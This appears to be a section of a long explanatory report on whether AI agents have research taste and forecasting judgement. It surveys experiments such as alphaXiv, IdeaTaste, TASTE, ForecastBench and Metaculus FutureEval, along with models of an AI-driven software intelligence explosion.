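In the experiments with copies, people chose every task, and a program usually scored the result. Scientists have to decide what to work on. *Research taste* is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at interpreting the results. Einstein showed it in 1907 when he began working on gravity, which few other physicists thought needed a new theory. If AI systems lack taste, people will have to supply it, and extra copies will only do more work on questions that people have already thought of.

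### The straight-A student

In *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 reply to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. His argument starts from his own career. He had always got top marks and could guess what examiners would ask, but he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent ideas that weren't already in a book, except for fairly useless variations on known ones.

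He concludes that a breakthrough requires someone to doubt what they have learned and ask a question nobody else has asked, so Newton and Einstein were not just scaled-up versions of good students. AI developers measure progress with very hard questions that have definite answers, so in his view they are building obedient students.

Wolf and Amodei both cite CRISPR. Amodei thinks better researchers would have seen its use for gene editing sooner, while Wolf thinks it took a rare willingness to look again at something familiar. The delay fits either explanation. Wolf's other main example, special relativity, supports his view only weakly because other physicists were close to it too. His career is also not typical, since olympiad scores predict research output quite well among people, though perhaps not among models.

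In 2025 Wolf also wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The Navier–Stokes proof makes this claim harder to defend, but it doesn't refute his main argument, because he already expected models to produce impressive proofs soon. He compares such proofs to a brilliant move in the board game Go, which answers a question set by the rules. He compares Einstein's achievement to inventing Go, and repeated this comparison in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported. Testing his argument therefore requires agents that choose their own questions.

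### Twelve weeks on alphaXiv

The largest such test ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). It involved 936 agents from 35 laboratories. More than 40 co-authors, from institutions including Stanford and MIT, analysed what the agents did, according to Times Higher Education. Their report, released on 19 November, is also a preprint.

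People in the laboratories chose the AI models, the broad themes and the budgets. The agents read the literature, chose specific hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. They produced 936 studies, typically one per agent. All the studies were computational, and many were about language models. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created, where they criticised one another's plans and sometimes retracted their own claims. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers.

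To compare the results with human work, two judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and similar recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average marks out of 10:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
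| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Both judges were AI models, which matters most for the marks on rigour. The study's researchers found that agents often overlooked errors in experimental code, and that reviewers who read only the text missed faults that running the code revealed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that rerunning the code and rechecking the data behind important criticisms reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all the agents' conclusions were wrong. There is no comparable figure for the human preprints. But a mark of 9 for rigour probably reflects how carefully the agents described their experiments more than whether the results were right.

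The difference in novelty looks small in the table, but by another measure, 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. If the 20 percent holds for all 936 studies, about 187 of them contained something new, as many as one would expect from 210 human papers. By that count, about four and a half agents' papers match one by a person. That might still be worthwhile, since agents can write papers quickly. But the calculation assumes that the agents' new ideas were as good as the people's and that different agents didn't have the same ones. Someone would also have to find the 187 papers, and the people running the experiment did have to sort through the agents' papers to decide which deserved attention.

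Without human direction, the agents mostly chose projects on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or minor variations on existing benchmarks. This closely resembles how Wolf describes himself as a doctoral student, but the cause may not be the one he gives. An agent with a limited budget and a few weeks may sensibly choose a small model and a modest question. Human researchers can also abandon a dull project before anyone sees it, whereas almost every agent seems to have published one.

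The laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody has fully checked their reports. Unreported help would probably have made the agents' choices look better than they were. The human papers in the comparison were ordinary preprints, and agents that introduce fewer new ideas than the average preprint are a long way from replacing an exceptional scientist, unless a few of their papers are far better than the rest, which can't be seen from the averages.

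### Promising directions and poor experiments

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent's work judged more strictly, by researchers who had already studied the same questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers' findings weren't public. It had six days, internet access, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

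The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality scored highest, with 3 and 2 out of 4. Quality scored 2 and 1 because the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. This is almost the reverse of the alphaXiv result, where the agents did well on rigour and badly on novelty. One likely reason is that the judges were different. An author who has spent months on a question can tell when an experiment couldn't have answered it, even if the paper describes that experiment thoroughly.

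The agents first proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the same experiment, adds that the reviewers found the proposals impressive. The agents then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of their credit. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

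Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. However, the original model and GPT-5.6 Sol both now have stronger successors.

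Other AI systems have had better reviews. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which wrote three papers for blind review at a conference workshop. One was accepted, though the workshop's standards are lower than the main conference's. *ScientistTwo* (2026) claims that its system writes papers good enough for the leading AI conferences, but the review scores behind this claim seem to come from an AI reviewing service.

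Kirgis and colleagues object that acceptance is weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Conference review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) avoids selective reporting by describing all five runs of a system that chose its own questions. AI reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop level.

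Earlier tests of AI ideas found a similar gap between a promising direction and a finished project. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes one in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas. An idea can seem original because more experienced researchers have already seen why it wouldn't work.

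### What researchers went on to do

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with what human researchers chose to do next. They had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Then they looked for the same ideas in papers people published between January and August 2026.

They divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. If $m_i$ is 1 when some proposal matches part $i$ of a human paper and 0 when none does, the paper's score is

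$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. Rare matches therefore count for more. If half of all papers shared their type of contribution with another paper but only one in 16 shared a research plan, matching a plan would be worth four times as much.

Human papers don't often match one another, and their average scores in the four areas were between 10 and 14 percent. The agents averaged only 18 percent of the human score. Making the population of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap, because their score levelled off well below the human level. The agents matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

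This partly contradicts Wolf, who thinks models are good at finding answers and bad at finding questions. Zhong and colleagues' agents found the questions people were working on more easily than the methods people used to answer them. But finding a question that hundreds of researchers are about to take up doesn't show that agents can find one nobody has dared to ask.

An agent with an idea as unusual as Einstein's in 1907 would also score badly, because no human paper would match it. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals without knowing where they came from. The proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest average ratings, so most of them were probably worse, though the experts could still have missed an exceptional one.

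Another reason for caution about the score is that Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, did better on it than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from July 2026. Llama scored 5.95 percent and Gemini 2.32 percent in machine learning systems when agents could see one another's proposals. Taste may not improve as models become more capable in other ways, or the score may reward something besides taste, such as proposals vague enough to match many papers.

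### Whether agents explore different questions

A large population of agents could make up for poor taste if it explored enough different questions. However, agents that choose freely tend to pick similar ones. Zhong and colleagues measured variety as the percentage of each proposal that didn't appear in any similar proposal. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85 percent, while proposals by copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 percent. Giving the agents a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, with the share of papers on each, didn't make their proposals more varied.

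Assigning each agent a topic and letting it see the proposals from earlier rounds raised the variety to 53 percent. But the agents' match with human ideas rose only from 1.4 to 2.3 percent, compared with a human level of 13.6 percent. Increasing the variety of agents' proposals seems to be much easier than improving their choices.

The same tendency appeared in Research City, a deployment in which about ten thousand agents have done research. Its "mayor" set one direction, improving the first and longest stage of training a language model. According to *A Society of Researchers* (2026), the agents' laboratories read the literature and converged on a single method, building a model from a smaller, already trained one. The mayor wrote later calls for proposals in response to the laboratories' papers, so the calls narrowed too. When one call named no direction, some laboratories chose unrelated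 topics. Narrowing can also be a sensible way to follow up a result. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers.

A little human guidance can strongly affect which questions an agent chooses. When Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that told the system which area to work in during development, the topics of its questions and papers changed substantially. The system formulated its own questions, but whoever wrote those sentences had already helped choose what it would study.

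### Measuring taste by agreement

Choosing between two proposals is easier to test than inventing one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The correct answer was the one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher.

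With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 percent, although both are among the strongest models on other tests. Fable 5 did better on pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, scoring 69 percent.

The estimate for people also needs qualifying. Baig and colleagues gave each proposal in a pair a score from a randomly chosen researcher, often a different one for each proposal, and checked whether the right proposal had the higher score. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. But people found it unusually easy to agree on these pairs. When researchers first read the proposals, they agreed only about 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss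 their disagreements, kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and dropped pairs whose scores were close.

Using expert agreement as the answer key is a reasonable way to give the test defensible answers, but it removes the cases in which taste might matter most. If one researcher sees the value of a proposal that everyone else dismisses, either the pair is excluded or that researcher is marked wrong. A model could score 100 percent by always choosing the proposal most experts prefer, and such a model would have advised Einstein against the work on gravity he began in 1907. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote all the proposals, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would recognise an exceptional human idea.

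An alternative is to judge ideas by their later influence, usually by counting citations. This method can recognize that a lone researcher was right, but only after most of the field agrees, which took more than thirty years in Mendel's case. Papers on popular topics also get more citations, so a model might learn to predict what will be fashionable without learning what is important.

### Why a clear score makes such a difference

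Agents do much better when somebody has already decided what counts as success. Kirgis and colleagues list several recent cases in which agents outperformed human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how efficiently a small language model trains. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the best methods from its automated researchers outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers on seven alignment failures, which are ways a model can behave contrary to its developers' intentions. This is evidence that agents can invent useful methods, but comparing the agents' best methods with the people's ideas favors whoever can test more methods.

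A simple model shows how much that advantage depends on being able to judge the results. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a researcher picks the most promising of $m$ ideas. If the researcher's judgement has a correlation of $r$ with true quality, the chosen idea will on average be better than a typical one by

$$r\,a_m\,\sigma,$$

where $a_m$ is the same factor as in the formula for the best of $m$ attempts, about 2.5 for a hundred. A reliable score makes $r$ equal to 1, so every extra attempt helps. If $r$ is 0, the choice is random and a million ideas are no better than one.

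In this model, a judge with correlation $r$ picks the better of two random ideas with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Being right 60 percent of the time corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.31, and 77 percent to about 0.75. With a hundred ideas to choose from, the better judge picks one that is 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the worse judge picks one that is 0.8 above. The worse judge would need about a billion ideas to do as well.

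These numbers illustrate the problem but do not estimate the real trade-off between quantity and judgement. The pairs in *TASTE* were easier than random ones, the correct answers were only people's opinions, and no real distribution of ideas follows a bell curve that far out. Still, even an enormous increase in quantity may not make up for poor judgement. Averaging the opinions of many copies would improve $r$ only if the copies made different mistakes.

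Human researchers have no score for open questions either. They rely on judgement built up over years of failed projects, and much of that judgement never appears in published papers. This may be why agents that have read the literature can name a promising direction but give up on it after a bad test, or carry on with one that a specialist would abandon. Their judgement could improve quickly if developers found a way to train models on long research projects, including unsuccessful ones.

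### What would show that agents had caught up

Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it cannot know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Historical discoveries would be hard to use, because nearly everything written since takes them for granted. The model would have to be trained only on data from before the discovery, and the examiners would have to avoid hinting at the answer through their choice of topic.

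A more direct test would give agents and human teams the same budget and let both choose their questions within a broad field. Someone would rerun the code, and then human experts would judge all the papers, including the failures, without knowing which side produced them. If the agents' papers introduced new concepts as often as the human teams' papers did, and other scientists later found those concepts equally useful, most of the gap on alphaXiv would have closed.

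Knowing how long others would have taken to reach the same ideas would also help show whether agents could replace an exceptional scientist. To estimate this, agents could write proposals and seal them so that no researcher could read them. Suppose an agent sealed a proposal in 2027 that most experts would have rejected, and human researchers independently had the same idea in 2035 and found that it worked. Publishing the proposal in 2027 might then have saved up to eight years. If the archive held a million proposals, one such match could be luck, so the agents would also have to select the few most promising proposals in advance.

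## Forecasting tournaments with people and AI systems

Forecasting is the part of decision-making where exceptional judgement is easiest to measure, because a question about next year's oil price or election can be answered within a year, while it can take decades to find out who had good research taste. In a forecasting tournament, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know what happened.

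### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$(q-o)^2,$$

where $q$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a government will fall by June. If it falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it survives, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. (Some tournaments use a version that doubles all these figures.)

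Exaggerating doesn't help. If the true chance of the event is $p$, the score will on average be

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term is bad luck that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. This penalty is often small. Someone who says 60 percent when the true chance is 70 scores only 0.01 worse, on average, than someone who says 70. After 50 questions like this, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 22 percent of the time. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 questions.

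### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with the help of thousands of volunteers. After the first year the project selected the most accurate 2 percent, about 60 people, and called them *superforecasters*. Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge those 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

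In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. Pure luck would have produced a correlation of about zero. They also report that about 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top 2 percent from one year to the next. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27 percent of the top group in place.

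Much of the difference is probably because the project put superforecasters in teams together, where they shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. Even these exceptional individuals seem to have owed part of their record to good colleagues. Each was also easy to replace, because removing one person from a group of 60 hardly changes its median forecast.

### The latest results on ForecastBench

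The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best models on a set of 200 questions. In the institute's later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who always gave about 72 percent to the outcome that occurred would score 0.081, and one who always gave about 68 percent would score 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

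By July 2026, the difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and superforecasters was too small to detect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was between 14 and 16 percent. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest lead for the superforecasters.

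The comparison is also indirect. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest models, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with people's performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

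Some of the questions suit computers particularly well. About half of the benchmark consists of "dataset" questions about series such as share prices, and in preliminary results 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on these. The "market" questions come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these too.

However, forecasters see the market's current price when they answer a market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Someone who copied the price would have done about as well as either, so scores on the market questions are weak evidence of which has better judgement.

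Earlier claims that AI systems match expert forecasters had even weaker support. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from those of expert forecasters. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concluded that the tests behind such claims had not ruled out luck or leakage. Leakage occurs when a system finds the answer online to a question that has already been resolved.

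### The Metaculus Cup and a direct comparison

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting website Metaculus holds the Cup every season, and hundreds of people and AI systems entered this one. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours, by his estimate, and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. In the previous Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

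A season has only about fifty questions, so the top rankings depend partly on luck. Entering more AI systems also makes it more likely that one of them will win by luck. Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters.

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments provide better evidence. Metaculus compares a team of ten experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on identical questions. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the Pros' forecasts from them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of

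$$\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{Pros' probability for what happened}}.$$

A negative score therefore means that the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. The last column below converts each score into the probability that the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the Pros had assigned it 70 percent.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
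|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap between the bots and the Pros. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In the summer, the gap was so small that two equally accurate teams would produce one at least as large about 93 percent of the time.

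Some individual people still did better than any individual bot. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

### What pooling adds

In 2024, combining many models seemed to be the way to get good forecasts from them. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and two other researchers, compared the pooled forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions with those of 925 people. The two crowds were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, although a test with 31 questions could have detected only a large difference. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Tetlock as saying that the people were educated, reasonably numerate adults, not superforecasters.

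For the Brier score, one can calculate exactly how much averaging helps. If $n$ forecasters give probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ with an average of $\bar q$, then

$$(\bar q-o)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (q_i-o)^2 - \frac1n\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

When forecasts are scored by squared error, so that lower is better, the score of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average score minus a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose three forecasters give 60, 70 and 80 percent to something that then happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097, while the pooled forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. A pooled forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average, but it can easily score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here. Three copies of a model that all say 70 percent gain nothing from pooling because they don't disagree.

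Predictably's *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* reports a small experiment, using 30 Metaculus questions, which shows that running more copies of a model can add little. Most of the outcomes were not yet known, so each bot was scored on how close it came to the human crowd's forecast, and a bot that was better than the crowd would have lost marks. Averaging five forecasts based on the same research barely improved the results. Running three web searches instead of one didn't help, even when models from three different companies did the searching. All three arrangements went badly wrong on the same three questions. A single run of a stronger model, GPT-5.1, did best and went badly wrong on only one question.

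Pooling helps more when different people have built the bots. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, as Wilson reports, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while the top ten scored −0.26. Pooling also seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. In the spring, the typical Pro was clearly more accurate than the typical bot on the top team, yet the Pro team and the top bot team almost tied.

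The quality of the bots made a larger difference than pooling their forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the combined forecasts of the ten best bots scored about 3 points higher than the best single bot. Over the preceding year, the score of a similarly chosen team rose by about 19 points. The questions and the competitors had changed, but it would be hard to attribute most of that rise to pooling.

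Better language models are only part of this improvement. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give different models the same simple instructions, and only one finished in the spring's top 20. The leading bots did more research and usually combined several forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* argues that once everyone has a frontier model, the software around it matters more. However, a survey can't easily separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people who chose it. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a more controlled comparison, in which eleven bots used the same model with different search tools and their scores were too close to tell apart.

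The human benchmark on ForecastBench is the median forecast of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update objected that it compared this median with a single model. That comparison was unfair to the models, but Cassi's system now combines several models, so both sides now use combined forecasts.

Running many copies of an AI system is most clearly useful for answering more questions. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. AI systems can also do research that few people would have time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question.

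### From forecasts to decisions

A forecast has an impact only if it changes what somebody does. A flood barrier that costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of damage in a flood is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 40 percent. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 35 to 45 percent would therefore change the decision, but one that raises it from 60 to 70 percent would not.

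Tournaments also give forecasters the questions, whereas a leader has to work out what to ask and what the options are. When American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. The crisis ended peacefully after a naval blockade and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. A superforecaster could have estimated how the Soviet Union would respond to each option, but only once somebody had thought of it. Forecasting skill also wouldn't have given anyone Kennedy's authority to act.

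AI systems may be able to help with the earlier steps. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, says the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future. He sells such a system, and his claim doesn't show that the models formulate the questions a government most needs answered.

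Decision-makers mostly need *conditional* forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a particular policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments usually cut taxes during recessions, for example, a tax cut may predict a weak economy without causing one. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can replay the same game with one decision changed.

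AI systems also have little track record on questions that take many years to resolve, and they can make the same mistakes as people. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

An AI system may also fail to act on a good forecast. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches. It calculated that 68 percent of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. The result comes from a press release about a single tournament, but it suggests that forecasting well and deciding well are partly separate skills.

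No controlled experiment seems to have compared the strategic decisions of AI systems and outstanding people using real outcomes. Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game in 2024 with 214 national-security experts and compared their choices with those of language models. The models could be more aggressive, but the crisis was invented, so nobody can know whose choices would have turned out better.

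The closest thing to a good test involves much smaller decisions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Kenyan business owners either an adviser based on GPT-4 or a standard business guide. After five months, the AI adviser had not changed business performance on average. Owners who had been doing well performed about 20 percent better with it, while those who had been doing badly performed about 10 percent worse. The weaker group had asked for help with harder problems. The model is now very old, and a newer one might give better advice, but the value of that advice would still depend partly on what people asked and which suggestions they followed.

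## How forecasts of AI progress put a number on talent

Many forecasts of how fast AI will advance depend on a feedback loop. AI companies already use their systems to help build better ones, and if the systems took over all of this work, each generation might develop the next one faster. Forecasters call the extreme case a *software intelligence explosion*, because the gains would come from better algorithms and data without more chips. How likely it is depends on how much the new systems would contribute as researchers, so a forecaster has to estimate how much more an abler researcher contributes, and how that compares with the effect of adding more researchers.

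The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have published models of this loop. The AI Futures Project assigns a separate number to good judgement, while Forethought expresses ability as an equivalent number of extra researchers.

### Taste as a multiplier

AI Futures (2025) divides the work of improving AI software into coding and research taste. In its model,

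$$\text{research effort} = \text{taste} \times \text{experiment throughput},$$

where throughput is the rate at which a company gets experiments done. A researcher with a taste of 2 gets as much out of one experiment as the median researcher gets out of two.

The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. On a bell curve, that percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Taste rises by the same percentage with every standard deviation, so a researcher $z$ standard deviations above the median has a taste of

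$$T(z) = 3.7^{z/3.1}.$$

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. The formula also applies to AI systems that are better than any person. At nine standard deviations, it gives a taste of about 45. Rounding 3.1 down to 3 and cubing 3.7 gives about 50 instead.

The evidence for a constant percentage gain per standard deviation of ability is a survey of 12 people. The modellers used the answers to compare the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with that between the median and the top researcher. The median ratio was 1.01 when the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 when they were the best of 100. A ratio of 1 means that each standard deviation adds the same percentage near the top as lower down, so this small survey suggests that the formula is reasonable up to about three standard deviations.

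The survey doesn't support the figure of 50. On a bell curve, a person nine standard deviations above the median would appear about once in nine billion billion people, so nobody has ever worked with one. The model also has an upper limit on taste, and each step adds less as a system approaches that limit. The limit makes little difference within the human range but matters a great deal far above it, and data about people can't show where the limit is.

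The model probably understates how much a top human researcher contributes. It treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' tastes, so replacing the best of 1,000 researchers with a median one would slow research by about 0.25 percent. In practice, the best researchers often decide what everybody else works on. When a reader raised this point, the modellers replied that they had meant to change the average but had run out of time. The problem matters less once AI systems do all the research, because every copy then has the same taste.

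In this model, extra coders can't easily make up for poor taste. Each extra coder speeds up experiments by less than the last, and the experiments also need computing power. Even unlimited coding would multiply the pace of research by only a limited factor, for which the modellers' 90 percent range is 2 to 201. No number of coders could match the gain from replacing median taste with top taste if the true factor is 2, but a large enough number could if it is 201.

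Research can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. At the median settings that AI Futures reports, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling of the AI systems' contribution would take 20 percent longer than the one before if nothing else improved. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. A larger gap between median and top researchers would make acceleration more likely, since each step up in ability would be worth more. The result also depends on how quickly AI systems improve, which the modellers estimated from how quickly systems had moved through the human range on other measures. Tests of research taste so far suggest that taste may lag behind those measures.

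### Ability as extra copies

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) measures AI software in terms of parallel copies. It counts an improvement in ability as one doubling of software if the improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, even if the number of copies stays the same.

Tom Davidson, one of the paper's authors, has illustrated this with round numbers. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more productive is worth as much as having three times as many researchers, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The parallelisation exponent is then

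$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 3} \approx 0.37.$$

Now suppose that a rare genius could make progress 10 times as fast. That takes about 5.7 steps of 1.5, and each step is worth three times as many researchers, so the genius is equivalent to

$$3^{5.7} \approx 510$$

times as many researchers. On a bell curve, about one person in 150 million is 5.7 standard deviations above average.

Davidson doesn't believe that 510 times as many average researchers could do what the genius does, and he suspects that no number could. He still thinks the calculation can give the right speed. A larger group of average researchers could probably keep up with a group that is only slightly more able. After that first comparison, the forecast depends on each further standard deviation in ability multiplying the pace by 1.5, and the number of researchers is only a unit of measurement.

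The 1.5 in this illustration is almost the same as the gain per standard deviation in the AI Futures Model. The two approaches therefore value ability similarly within the human range, and the main difference is in how they treat numbers. AI Futures objects that parallel workers are "a much less natural unit" than taste. The objection seems right, because the exchange rate between the two depends so heavily on λ:

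| Effect of adding researchers | How many times as many researchers match a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 10 |
| λ = 0.6 | 46 |
| λ = 0.5 | 100 |
| λ = 0.37 | 510 |
| λ = 0.3 | 2,200 |
| λ = 0.15 | 4.6 million |
| Logarithmic | 390 million |
| Levels off below tenfold | no number |

With logarithmic returns, each tripling of the number of researchers adds the same amount to the pace instead of multiplying it. If the first tripling raises the pace from 1 to 1.5, the second raises it to 2 and the third to 2.5. Reaching 10 takes 18 triplings, or about 390 million times as many researchers. Davidson's version gives the same result for the first tripling, so a test that only tripled the number of researchers couldn't show which version is right.

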